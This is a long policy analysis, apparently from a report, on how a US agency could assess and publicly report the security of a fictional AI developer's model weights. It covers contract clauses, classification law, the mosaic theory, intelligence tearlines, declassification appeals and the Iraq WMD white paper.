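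A nondisclosure agreement can be stricter than any of these laws. Larkmoor might ask the team to keep its conclusions, or even its visit, secret. The agency cannot contract out of FOIA, so such a promise does not by itself block a request for records. But FOIA only helps people who know what to ask for, and it doesn't oblige officials to write a readable summary. A contract can also easily leave publication out. The early agreements on testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, for example, made no provision for public transparency.

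Secrecy agreements also bind the company's staff. If Larkmoor's head of security receives clearance to read the classified findings, she must promise not to reveal them. She could then know that her company's press release is misleading but be unable to explain why.

### Whether secrecy gets companies to share more

The argument for strong protections is that companies would not take part without them. In the 1990s a presidential commission found infrastructure owners reluctant to share confidential business information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*. CISA (2024) says its protection encourages participation in security assessments. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups wrote to Congress that AI systems can now exploit software flaws at machine speed, and that fast sharing among defenders depends on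 the legal certainty the 2015 Act provides.

It is reasonable to expect some effect, but CISA is promoting its own programme and the business groups want the protection for their members. The lapses of the 2015 Act offer a rough test. In October 2026 Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers. Computer Weekly reported that the autumn 2025 lapse seemed to have had limited effect on sharing.

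This doesn't show that the shields are useless. The lapses were short, companies had reason to expect a renewal, and established members may share out of habit. Sharing also fell short of what one would hope for while the law was in force. The main federal system for automatically exchanging indicators carries mostly those from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). An indicator is also a small thing to share, often just the address of a malicious website. Letting a government team attack your main data centre is a much larger favour, and nobody has good data on how many labs would refuse without legal protection.

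The case against this secrecy is that it hides weaknesses from people who could act on them. If Larkmoor voluntarily discloses under the 2002 law that it has a second copy of the weights, a customer suing over a later theft cannot use that submission directly. If it does so under the 2015 Act, a regulator cannot rely on the disclosure to bring an enforcement action. When the law conceals even the names of participants, outsiders cannot tell a lab that refused a test from one that passed.

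Most arguments for secrecy are about protecting details, such as network diagrams and unpatched flaws, while most arguments against it are about publishing conclusions. An agency can therefore promise to keep the details strictly secret and still insist on publishing its conclusions. Some companies will refuse because they fear a bad conclusion. That is a real drawback, but the public would get little assurance from an assessment that could only report good news.

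### Redaction rules in California, New York and Europe

A few laws already set rules for how AI companies redact documents they publish. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights. A developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

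If Larkmoor blacked out two paragraphs, this rule would require it to say what kind of information it removed and why. It might write, "We removed the locations of our backup weights because they would help a thief." Readers would then know roughly what is missing and could judge whether the reason is plausible. But Larkmoor makes the redactions itself, and no outsider has to approve them before publication.

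New York's legislature dealt with that problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Developers could make similar redactions in the versions they published, but on request the attorney general could see a copy redacted only where federal law required it. The attorney general could then compare the two and catch a company that hid too much. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

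Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, dated July 2025, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office gets the full documents, except that a company may redact a model report where national security law requires it. A classified American finding about Larkmoor could therefore be missing from the AI Office's copy as well.

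All three sets of rules govern documents that a company writes about itself. None of them gives an outside assessor the right to publish a finding that the company dislikes, so the contract has to grant that right.

### Clauses for Larkmoor to sign

Larkmoor and the agency should sign something like the following before testing starts on 8 September.

1. Larkmoor consents to a public statement about this assessment, whatever the result, under the ten headings in the annex. It may not withdraw this consent once testing has begun.
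2. Larkmoor will fix every serious weakness within 30 days of the end of testing, and the agency will then retest. If a repair needs longer, Larkmoor will name a date, and the statement will give that date and the seriousness of the weakness.
3. The agency will publish the statement within 30 days of the end of the retest. If publication would help someone exploit an open weakness, the agency may wait up to 90 days more, but must announce the delay.
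4. Larkmoor will receive the draft ten working days before publication. It may point out factual errors and details that would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. The agency will decide what to change and keep a record of each request.
5. Larkmoor may not veto, edit or delay the agency's conclusions. If it disagrees with them, the agency will publish its reply, of up to 300 words, beside the statement.
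6. Larkmoor will label anything that it submits under the 2002 or 2015 law and keep it separate. It will not use either law to submit a fact that the annex requires the agency to publish.
7. If Larkmoor withdraws or refuses access that it had agreed to, the agency may say so publicly.
8. The agency will publish this agreement when testing ends.

The annex lists the ten elements of a good statement, from the claim tested to the kinds of material withheld. The agency should adopt California's rule and give a reason for withholding each kind. It must also clear the draft for release before showing it to Larkmoor, because the company's uncleared staff could not lawfully read it otherwise.

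Testing ends on 16 October, and Larkmoor then has until 15 November to make repairs. The retest ends on 20 November and the statement is due by 20 December. The repair to the cooling contractor's connection will miss the November repair deadline, so the statement gives its new date, 31 March 2027. Without the option of a later date, Larkmoor would be tempted to rush the repair or argue that the weakness isn't serious.

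Clause 8 is there because the public is not a party to the agreement, and the two parties may not insist on publication themselves. If the result is embarrassing, Larkmoor won't complain if the agency fails to publish a statement, and the agency may prefer to keep a cooperative partner happy. Once the agreement is public, journalists and legislators know that a statement is due and can ask for it.

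Larkmoor's lawyers will probably fight hardest over clause 5. Anthropic kept a right to veto or redact an outside review of its risk report, although it redacted nothing. If Larkmoor insists on the same right, the agency could still go ahead with the assessment to get the repairs made, but any statement it publishes should disclose that Larkmoor had this right.

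## Judging what can be released safely

Larkmoor has consented to a public statement, but only the government can decide which findings are state secrets. Officials use the rules Obama (2009) set in *Executive Order 13526*, which appears to be still in force and unamended. In a declaration for the FBI, Napier (2026) cited it as the order under which the bureau reviews information for classification. According to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*, a later president told agencies to report on whether their policies made them classify more than critical national security interests required. He asked for recommendations but did not change the test for classification.

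### The legal test

Under section 1.1 of the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold.

1. She has written authority to classify.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. She can identify or describe damage to national security that its disclosure could reasonably cause.

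An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, though nobody can enforce that rule in court.

The category that best fits a lab assessment is section 1.4(g), on the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure "relating to the national security". Unlike the neighbouring category on nuclear safeguards, which covers only government programmes, it does not require the government to own the system. A private company's servers can therefore qualify if officials can connect them to national defence or foreign relations. Officials could easily make that connection for the weights of a model that is good at hacking, but would find it hard to make for Larkmoor's payroll software. The intercepted messages about the cooling contractor fall under a separate category for intelligence sources and methods.

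Section 1.7(a) forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Officials therefore may not classify the October result to protect Larkmoor's reputation.

The ban's weakness is that it depends on the official's purpose, and someone who wants to spare Larkmoor can often find a security reason that is also true. Challenges are a partial check on this. Obama told agencies to let anyone with authorised access challenge a classification without retribution, and to tell challengers of their right to appeal to an interagency panel. Larkmoor's head of security could use this route if she had clearance and the agency classified the bare result. Outsiders must request declassification instead.

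### Facts the company already knows

The second condition prevents officials from classifying Larkmoor's own inventory, which lists the second copy of the weights. They can classify their report that the team found the copy, because the government produced that report. Larkmoor could then lawfully tell a customer about the copy, but an official who read the same fact aloud from the report would break the rules.

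The boundary is less clear for documents a company writes at the government's request. If the agency pays Larkmoor to describe its own weaknesses, the description was arguably produced for the government. Larkmoor should therefore keep its ordinary repair records separate from anything it writes for the agency.

Classifying the finding about the second copy would also make the problem harder to fix, since most of the engineers who would delete the copy have no clearance. The agency would do better to leave the finding unclassified and rely on the contract's secrecy terms until the copy is deleted.

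Under the order, a leak does not declassify information, so publicity does not free officials to discuss it. *National Security Deference* (2022) describes a case involving the detainee Abu Zubaydah, in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm the existence of a secret American prison in Poland, even though the public already knew about it. Similarly, if newspapers reported that a foreign service was watching Larkmoor's cooling contractor, the agency still could not confirm it.

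### When harmless facts add up

Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that meets the usual test for classification and that no item reveals by itself. Training slides from the Department of Justice go further and say that an agency may classify its own harmless information if a reader could work out a secret by combining it with facts that are already public, which is known as the mosaic effect.

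Larkmoor's statement could help reveal where its one open weakness is. The draft gives a deadline of 31 March 2027 for fixing it. If Larkmoor also warns its customers that it will shut down its cooling system in the last week of March, the two facts together would suggest that the weakness is in the cooling system, though neither helps a thief much alone. Before settling the wording, the agency should ask Larkmoor which public notices will mention the work.

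American courts have accepted mosaic arguments for decades. In *Halkin v. Helms* (Robb, 1978), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War and wanted the NSA to admit or deny intercepting their messages. Judge Robb reasoned that a foreign government in touch with several of the plaintiffs could compare those whose messages had been intercepted with those whose messages had not, and work out which communication circuits the agency monitored. The court let the government stay silent. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that Congress had already exposed much of one of the two interception programmes at issue and that his colleagues had taken the government's claims at face value.

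The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War research on brainwashing and behaviour control. It let the CIA withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer could often use these to identify the researchers. The CIA's director had already named the institutions that did not object, out of 80 in total, but the Court held that the agency did not therefore have to name the rest. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He pointed out that the CIA had won under a law on intelligence sources, without having to show that disclosure would harm national security.

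David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in 2005. In the abstract, posted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he called the theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies and courts applied it in ways that nobody could falsify. In WNYC Studios' interview *Sum of Its Parts*, he added that people combine facts whenever they learn anything, so an agency can make the argument about nearly any document. An agency with a weak case will be tempted to use it. In his worst example, a court let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without considering the facts of each case.

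Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which the mosaic argument had failed. Gerstein, a reporter, had asked for summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay telling the target. The government argued that the figures would help adversaries evade such searches, but the judge was not persuaded. The Department of Justice (2005) had itself announced that April that the government had sought 155 of these warrants in a little over three years.

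The government replies that judges and critics cannot see the other information that bears on whether a release is safe. The D.C. Circuit (2003), which also decided *Halkin*, accepted this argument in a case about people detained after the 2001 attacks. A lower court had ordered the government to release the detainees' names, partly because terrorist groups probably knew which of their members were missing. The appeals court reversed the order, reasoning that a complete list would show where the investigation had concentrated and that official confirmation would remove any doubt a group still had about who had been detained. Judge Tatel dissented and, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003), stressed the public's interest in how the government treated the detainees.

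There is some reason to think the danger is growing that someone could combine separate disclosures into something sensitive. In the early 1980s, the FBI took this danger seriously enough to run a test called Operation Mosaic, which Judge Williams mentioned in a later case. Combining disclosures no longer takes a large team of analysts. HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a government statistician, on how AI can do it. The agency could use AI in the same way to check its own draft, by giving a model the draft and the public record and seeing what it infers.

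Pozen's standard of proof seems right, even if the government is right about the danger. An official who objects to a sentence on mosaic grounds should have to write down the whole inference: which other facts a reader would need, how he could get them, and what he would then know. That knowledge must itself deserve secrecy. If he would learn only that Larkmoor failed a test and has since repaired the fault, the objection is about embarrassment.

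### Two calculations to make before publishing

Suppose the agency tests five developers and announces only that one of them failed. A reader who knows nothing else should give each developer a one-in-five chance of having failed. If two developers truthfully announce that they passed, the chance rises to one in three for each of the others. If four do, the reader can tell which one failed.

Less conclusive facts can do most of the damage too. Say one developer advertises for engineers to rebuild its access controls urgently, and a developer that failed is ten times as likely to place such an advertisement as one that passed. The chance that this developer failed becomes:

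(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71%

Developers that pass will want to say so, which means the agency can't promise anonymity to the one that failed unless all five agree to keep their results private. The CIA could name the institutions that consented because there were 80 in total, and presumably many of them refused. With only five labs, naming those that consent nearly identifies the rest.

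Averages cause a different problem. Suppose the five developers have an average score of 3.2. One leaves the programme, and the next published average, for the remaining four, is 3.5. Anyone can work out the score of the one that left:

(5 × 3.2) − (4 × 3.5) = 16 − 14 = 2

Rounding to one decimal place gives no protection if the scores are whole numbers, because no other totals produce those averages. The inferred score does assume that the other four developers' scores stayed the same. If those four gained one point in total after the first round, they started with a total of 13, and the developer that left had 3. Labs usually fix problems between tests, so a reader who forgets this will probably underrate the developer that left, and a false inference can hurt a company as much as a true one.

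The agency could hold back the second average until the group has changed further. It should not recalculate the first average to cover only the four that stayed, since that would remove the remaining uncertainty. Publishing every developer's score by name, with consent given before the tests, avoids the problem altogether.

### A rule for each kind of finding

Officials can make most release decisions faster if they first separate the findings by kind.

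| Kind of finding | Example at Larkmoor | Release rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | The team opened a copy of the weights | Publish on the agreed date, with the company's name |
| Affected control | Weak access controls on a research cluster | Give only the number and seriousness of open weaknesses; describe the control in general terms after a successful retest |
| Attack route | The steps that led to the second copy | Tell the company at once and other exposed companies in confidence; publish general lessons once the route is closed at all of them |
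| Intelligence on attackers | A foreign service is studying the cooling contractor | Withhold unless the agency that collected it agrees to release |
| Government method | The technique that got the team into the office network | Withhold while an agency uses it or a thief could copy it |

One sentence in the classified report may contain several kinds of information. For example, "A foreign service could enter through the contractor's maintenance connection" combines intelligence with an attack route, and officials should separate the two before judging what can be released safely. Separating information also helps with repairs, because the agency can tell Larkmoor's engineers which setting to change on the office network without explaining how the team got past it, though a good engineer may guess how.

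Section 1.5(a) of the order can be used to delay release until a weakness is repaired, although the order has no special rule for this. An official who classifies information must set a date or event on which it will automatically be declassified. For an attack route, the event could be a retest showing that the repair worked. An event alone would reward a company for never finishing the repair, so the official should also set a final date, with declassification at whichever comes first. If the weakness is still dangerous on that date, the official can extend the classification, and the agency should announce the extension.

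The contract with Larkmoor also limits delay, and the longest postponement it allows ends on 20 March 2027, eleven days before the deadline for replacing the maintenance connection. The agency therefore cannot count on holding the whole statement until the repair is finished, and has to write one that is safe to publish while the connection is open. The existing draft mostly does this, because it gives the number of open weaknesses and the deadline but doesn't say where the weakness is.

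In harder cases, officials have to weigh the harm of releasing a finding against the harm of withholding it. Release is more harmful the more a thief would learn that he could not easily discover himself, and the longer the weakness will stay open. Withholding harms customers who go on trusting a weak system, and other labs that may have the same fault and don't know to look for it. Larkmoor would also feel less pressure to finish its repairs. Once Larkmoor has protected the second copy, a thief would learn little from the October result, while the public would learn most of what they need. The break-in technique would teach a thief a lot and the public little. When the two harms are close, a short delay with a fixed end is usually the better choice, because officials cannot undo a publication.

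Even intelligence may be worth releasing. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court noted that the national interest can make it "advisable, or even imperative" to disclose information that may expose a source. It cited President Kennedy, who had to release sensitive intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba to justify his response. If the foreign service were about to attack through the cooling contractor, and a dozen other data centres used the same firm, a public warning might be worth the loss of the intercepts. The agency could start by warning those data centres privately.

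Explaining a refusal can also reveal information, as the Court observed. The draft statement on Larkmoor mentions withheld "technical details and intelligence". If the statement on a rival mentioned only technical details, a foreign service could conclude that American officials knew something about Larkmoor's attackers. The agency should use the same sentence for every lab, such as "We do not publish any intelligence we may hold about attackers." That wording is true whether or not the agency holds any. If the intelligence would change the conclusion, the agency must narrow the published claim until it is true given everything the agency knows.

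## Writing and clearing the unclassified summary

Once officials know which findings they can release, someone has to write the public text and get every agency involved to approve it. American intelligence agencies routinely do something similar. When police officers or foreign partners also need a secret report, the analyst writing it often adds a shorter version at the bottom without the sensitive details. Analysts call this a tearline, because a reader could tear the page at that point and pass on the lower part.

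### How tearlines work

A tearline gives the substance of a more secret report without identifying its sources, methods or other operational details. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, set the rules for tearlines in 2012 in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. Under the directive, a tearline's facts and judgments must be consistent with the original report's. Its classification should be lower "when possible", so some tearlines are still secret.

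An agency must attach a tearline to any report that contains threat information and is marked ORCON, meaning the agency that wrote it controls who else sees it. National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily briefs and finished assessments that draw on every kind of source are exempt, but their recipients can ask for a tearline. They must say what they want it for and who will read it, and they may suggest wording, subject to the originating agency's approval. The agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. It must explain any refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. Agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the director of national intelligence.

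The writer may leave out whole categories of material, including counterintelligence, covert action, Sensitive Compartmented Information and anything a foreign government supplied under restrictions. She should still tell readers how far to trust the information. For raw reports about domestic threats, she has to label the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible".

The classified report on Larkmoor, the invented developer, would probably count as a finished assessment, so nobody would have to write a tearline for it unless a recipient asked. A raw report that a foreign service was targeting the cooling contractor might need an unclassified tearline, because an ODNI directive requires one for unevaluated threat information that identifies a specific domestic target. But the agency could be allowed to omit most of what made the report interesting. The directive binds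 only intelligence agencies, which include the NSA but not CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. An agency that approves a tearline for a few data-centre operators has not agreed to publish it, so the duty to publish has to come from the contract with Larkmoor.

### Likelihood, confidence and sources

Readers of a tearline can't see the evidence, so they depend on words such as "probably" to judge how likely a conclusion is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) assigns each such word a fixed range of probabilities.

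| Term | Alternative term | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The draft statement on Larkmoor concludes that a well-resourced criminal group "would probably fail" to steal the weights. On this scale, "probably" leaves the group a 20% to 45% chance of success, which is probably much higher than most customers would guess from the wording. The agency should print the range beside the word. If it means a 90% chance of failure, it should write "very likely".

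Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the amount and quality of the evidence. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can have high confidence that the chance of heads is even. Because readers confuse the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI did not define the confidence levels, and according to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently as a result. The public therefore learns little from "moderate confidence" unless the agency adds its reason.

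Analysts must also separate what they observed from what they assumed, and explain any change from an earlier judgment. The Larkmoor draft does the second by stating that the company's claim was false in October and describing what has improved since.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to number their sources in endnotes and describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its age, access or possible bias. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. But agencies must remove all of this before they release a product to the public, who are least able to find the evidence elsewhere.

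The loss need not be as great for a lab assessment. Directive 206 applies to products based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information, whereas the main evidence about Larkmoor is what the government team did there. The agency can describe that work in the text of the statement.

### Why it helps to write the public version first

Officials can write a full classified report and then cut it down, or they can decide at the outset what the public will read. ODNI favours the second approach. In Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), it tells analysts to begin by working out who their readers are and what classification those readers can receive. If two reports are similarly credible and contain similar information, analysts should use the less classified one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*,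 which marks withdrawn directives, lists 203, 206, 208 and 209 without marking them as withdrawn.

Suppose the secret report concluded that criminals could have reached Larkmoor's second copy of the weights, citing an intercepted message in which a gang offered to sell a login for the research cluster. If a reviewer cut the message, the conclusion would have no visible support, and a cautious reviewer might then cut the conclusion too. A writer who planned for release would have based the conclusion on the break-in, since the team had itself opened the copy. The intercept could go in the classified annex as extra evidence.

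Analysts may start to prefer conclusions they can publish. An agency that thought only about its public statement might neglect the foreign service's interest in the cooling contractor. So the secret report still has to cover everything, and the public version has to be faithful to it. ODNI requires facts, judgments, confidence levels and probability language to match across versions.

Planning also saves time. To publish on Friday 18 December, just before its contractual deadline, the agency must get the draft to Larkmoor ten working days earlier, on 4 December. It has to clear the draft first, which leaves two weeks after the retest ends on 20 November. Reviewers could manage this if they had approved the sentences on scope, attacker and methods in October and had only the results left to read.

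### One secret finding, sentence by sentence

The classified report on Larkmoor might contain this paragraph about the weakness that is still open.

> (1) Intercepted messages show that a foreign intelligence service has been collecting the work schedules of Larkmoor's cooling contractor. (2) Our team logged in to the contractor's maintenance connection with a password that an engineer had reused, and took control of building equipment at the main data centre. (3) For six days the team tried to reach the model weights from there, using the technique that had got it into the office network, but found no way to do so. (4) A well-resourced criminal group is very unlikely to be able to steal the weights through this connection. (5) We have moderate confidence in that judgment, because a patient group could spend months on the problem. (6) The foreign service has a roughly even chance of succeeding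 within a year. (7) Larkmoor will replace the connection by 31 March 2027.

| Sentence | What it would expose | Edit | What the edit costs the reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A source: the intercepted messages | Delete | She doesn't learn that a state is interested in Larkmoor's supplier |
| 2 | An open weakness: where it is and how to use it | Say only that one serious weakness is open | She can't check whether her own company has the same problem |
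| 3 | A method: the technique | Keep the six days and the result; compare the technique with what criminals have | She has to take the agency's word for how good the search was |
| 4 | The location, through "this connection" | Say "it"; add the percentage range | Almost nothing |
| 5 | Nothing | Keep | Nothing |
| 6 | The source again, and the weakness's value to a state | Replace with a general warning about states | She loses the most worrying judgment in the paragraph |
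| 7 | The location, through "the connection" | Say "the weakness" | Almost nothing |

The public text would then read:

> One serious weakness remains open. We spent six days looking for a way to reach the model weights through it, using techniques at least as good as those of a well-resourced criminal group, and found none. It is very unlikely (5% to 20%) that such a group could steal the weights through this weakness. We have moderate confidence in that judgment, because a patient group could spend months on the problem. A capable state would have a better chance, but we do not publish estimates of states' chances against any lab. Larkmoor has promised to close the weakness by 31 March 2027.

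This estimate is more favourable than the overall one because it covers only one way in, and a gang could use others that the team never found.

A reviewer in a hurry would have deleted sentence 3 because it mentions a secret technique, but the comparison with criminals' techniques keeps most of what the reader needs. Sentence 6 is harder to replace, because the general warning is true of almost every lab and doesn't show that the danger at Larkmoor is unusually high. An allied government deciding whether to rely on Larkmoor would want that estimate and could ask for it through classified channels, which aren't open to an ordinary customer.

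Other data centres that use the same contractor also go without a warning. A tearline written for them could help, such as "Firms that maintain data-centre cooling may be targets. Check who can log in to your equipment remotely." The agency that intercepted the messages would have to approve even those two sentences.

### How clearance spoils a good draft

Review can make the text worse. A nervous reviewer might replace the first sentence with "Some residual exposure relating to third-party facilities providers is under active remediation." This version would help a thief more than the original, even though it sounds more discreet, because "facilities providers" points towards the contractor. It also leaves out how many weaknesses are open and how serious they are.

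Caveats are easy to lose because they look like padding. An editor short of space may cut the sentence that says how confident the assessors are, or change "found none" to "there is none". The US government's 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons, the public version of a secret estimate, also lost caveats, with much greater consequences.

Reviewers can also take so long that the finding is out of date by the time they finish. If four agencies reviewed the Larkmoor statement one after another, and each took six weeks, they would finish on 7 May 2027. The statement lapses on 31 May, so readers could use it for only 24 days. If all four reviewed it at the same time, they would finish on 1 January, still after the contract's deadline. The lead agency could ask them to accept the seven-day limit that ODNI sets for routine tearline requests.

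Several agencies can ruin a statement through edits that are each reasonable. If five agencies each remove a different two sentences from a 20-sentence statement, they cut half of it, although each thinks it made a light edit. One might take out the six days, another the percentage range and a third the repair date. The lead agency should require anyone who objects to a sentence to give a reason and propose a replacement. One editor should then check the whole text against the ten elements promised in the contract, and have the power to send it back if any is missing.

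### Getting more released afterwards

If people learn too little from the published statement, they can try to get the secret report itself declassified. The simplest route is for the agency to do it voluntarily. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency head may, in exceptional cases, release information that still meets the test for classification if the public interest outweighs the harm. Directors can declassify on a large scale when they want to. On 11 September 2026, the CIA announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had declassified 71 items from the president's daily briefs about the attacks of 2001.

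Outsiders can't count on this. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, pressed for almost two decades for the release of important records on the 9/11 attacks, according to its *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). Congress can also order a review by statute, as it did in the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025).

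A member of the public can instead request a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency must reconsider whether a particular document should stay classified. The request must describe the document well enough for staff to find it. The agency has a year to decide, and another 180 days if the requester appeals within the agency. A journalist who asked for the Larkmoor report on 18 December 2026 might wait until December 2027 for a first answer and until the middle of 2028 for a decision on appeal, long after the public statement had lapsed.

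If the agency denies her appeal or misses either deadline, she can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, ODNI and the national security adviser's office, and the CIA can add a voting member when its information is at issue. A majority of the members present can overrule an agency, according to the rules as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a regulations website. Only the president can reverse the panel's decision.

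The panel has often ruled against agencies. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for disclosure, counted the panel's decisions up to fiscal year 2015. ISCAP (2019) published the figures for 2018 and 2019. The 2024 figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the panel's staff.

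| Fiscal years | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret | At least partly released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2015 | Over 2,400 | 694 | Over 1,100 | About 600 | About 75% |
| 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

These rates probably overstate the chance of success for anyone who requests a recent lab assessment. A small group of researchers and historians has filed most of the appeals, as LLRX's *Unlocking History* found, and much of what they ask for is decades old. In 2024, for example, the panel released in full papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961. An agency would have a much better reason to keep an unrepaired weakness at a data centre secret. The panel also upheld two CIA refusals in 2026 to confirm or deny that records existed, according to ISOO's *Interagency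 Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page, and an agency might respond the same way to a request about a lab.

The wait for a decision on an appeal is a bigger obstacle than the odds of success. The backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019 and was still above 1,200 in August 2026. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones. At that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. ISOO's annual figures for the panel don't include an average wait, but appeals decided in 2026 had case numbers beginning with years from 2008 to 2023, which suggests waits of about three to 18 years.

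More than half of the panel's backlog comes from agencies missing their deadlines, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under procedures that ISOO (2026) issued in August, the panel can vote to return these cases to the agencies. An agency that left a request unanswered for a year then gets another year to answer it, plus 30 days for the paperwork. This may reduce the panel's backlog without getting requesters an answer any sooner.

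Referral adds to the delay. An agency can't declassify another agency's information, so it sends those passages to that agency for a decision. The Larkmoor report could go to the NSA for the intercepts, to the agency that uses the break-in technique abroad, and perhaps to the FBI. ISOO issued guidance in July 2026 on which historical information reviewers should refer to the State Department, but that won't help with a report written this autumn.

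The August procedures could matter more for later assessments than for the first one. Agencies must now update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings, and the panel's staff will look for appeals whose outcomes could settle many others. If the panel ruled that the result alone of a lab's security test should be public, agencies would have to take that into account when they classified the next lab's result.

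## Checking the public version against the secret one

The public usually cannot compare a summary with the secret report behind it until after people have acted on the summary. On 4 October 2002, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons, a week before Congress voted on the use of force. American troops invaded in March 2003. The White House released an extract from the secret version that July, according to the National Security Archive, and the CIA released more of it in June 2004.

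### Two versions of the evidence on Iraq

The secret version was a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint and most authoritative judgment on a subject. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) describes the white paper as the public's only look at that intelligence. A chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the white paper with the Estimate. The committee's staff spent a year on the prewar intelligence, interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages of documents. These are some of the passages that differ.

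| Subject | Secret estimate | White paper | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq is again making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX | Iraq is again making chemical agents, "probably including" those four | A judgment became a fact |
| Chemical stockpile | Analysts have "little specific information", but Iraq probably has 100 to 500 tonnes | Iraq probably has a few hundred tonnes | The admission of thin evidence disappeared |
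| Biological attack | Iraq could use bombs, missiles, sprayers or covert operatives | The same list, with the American homeland added as a potential target | The threat moved closer to the reader |
| Drones | Iraq probably means them to carry biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" believe that Iraq probably means them for this | The dissent disappeared |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium; the State and Energy departments disagree | Most specialists think so, but "some" disagree | The dissenters lost their names |

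In the secret version, analysts usually opened a finding with "we assess that". The white paper's editors left that phrase out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The "probably" in the first row doesn't make up for the omission, because it shows only that analysts were unsure which agents Iraq was making, not that they were inferring it was making any.

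Removing the dissenters' names was a serious loss, because the Energy Department had the government's centrifuge specialists and the Air Force knew a lot about drones. A reader told that "some" specialists disagreed would probably imagine a few stubborn sceptics, and wouldn't guess that they included the people best qualified to judge.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank that made its own comparison of the two versions, concluded that the agencies had apparently misrepresented their own intelligence. Nobody has fully explained how the changes came about. Officials merged an existing white paper with declassified parts of the estimate, and Senate staff told the Los Angeles Times that after a year they were still trying to trace the source of the key differences. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft of the white paper from July 2002, two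 months before Congress insisted on an estimate, so the public text was older than the document it supposedly summarised. If officials write the public version first, somebody has to check it line by line against the finished secret report.

Even an exact public copy of the secret estimate would have misled people. Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. An honest summary would have shown voters how unsure the analysts were, but they couldn't have learned from it that Iraq had no such stockpiles. Comparing the two texts can show whether a summary is faithful, but not whether the secret report is right.

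### A presidential claim and a secret memo

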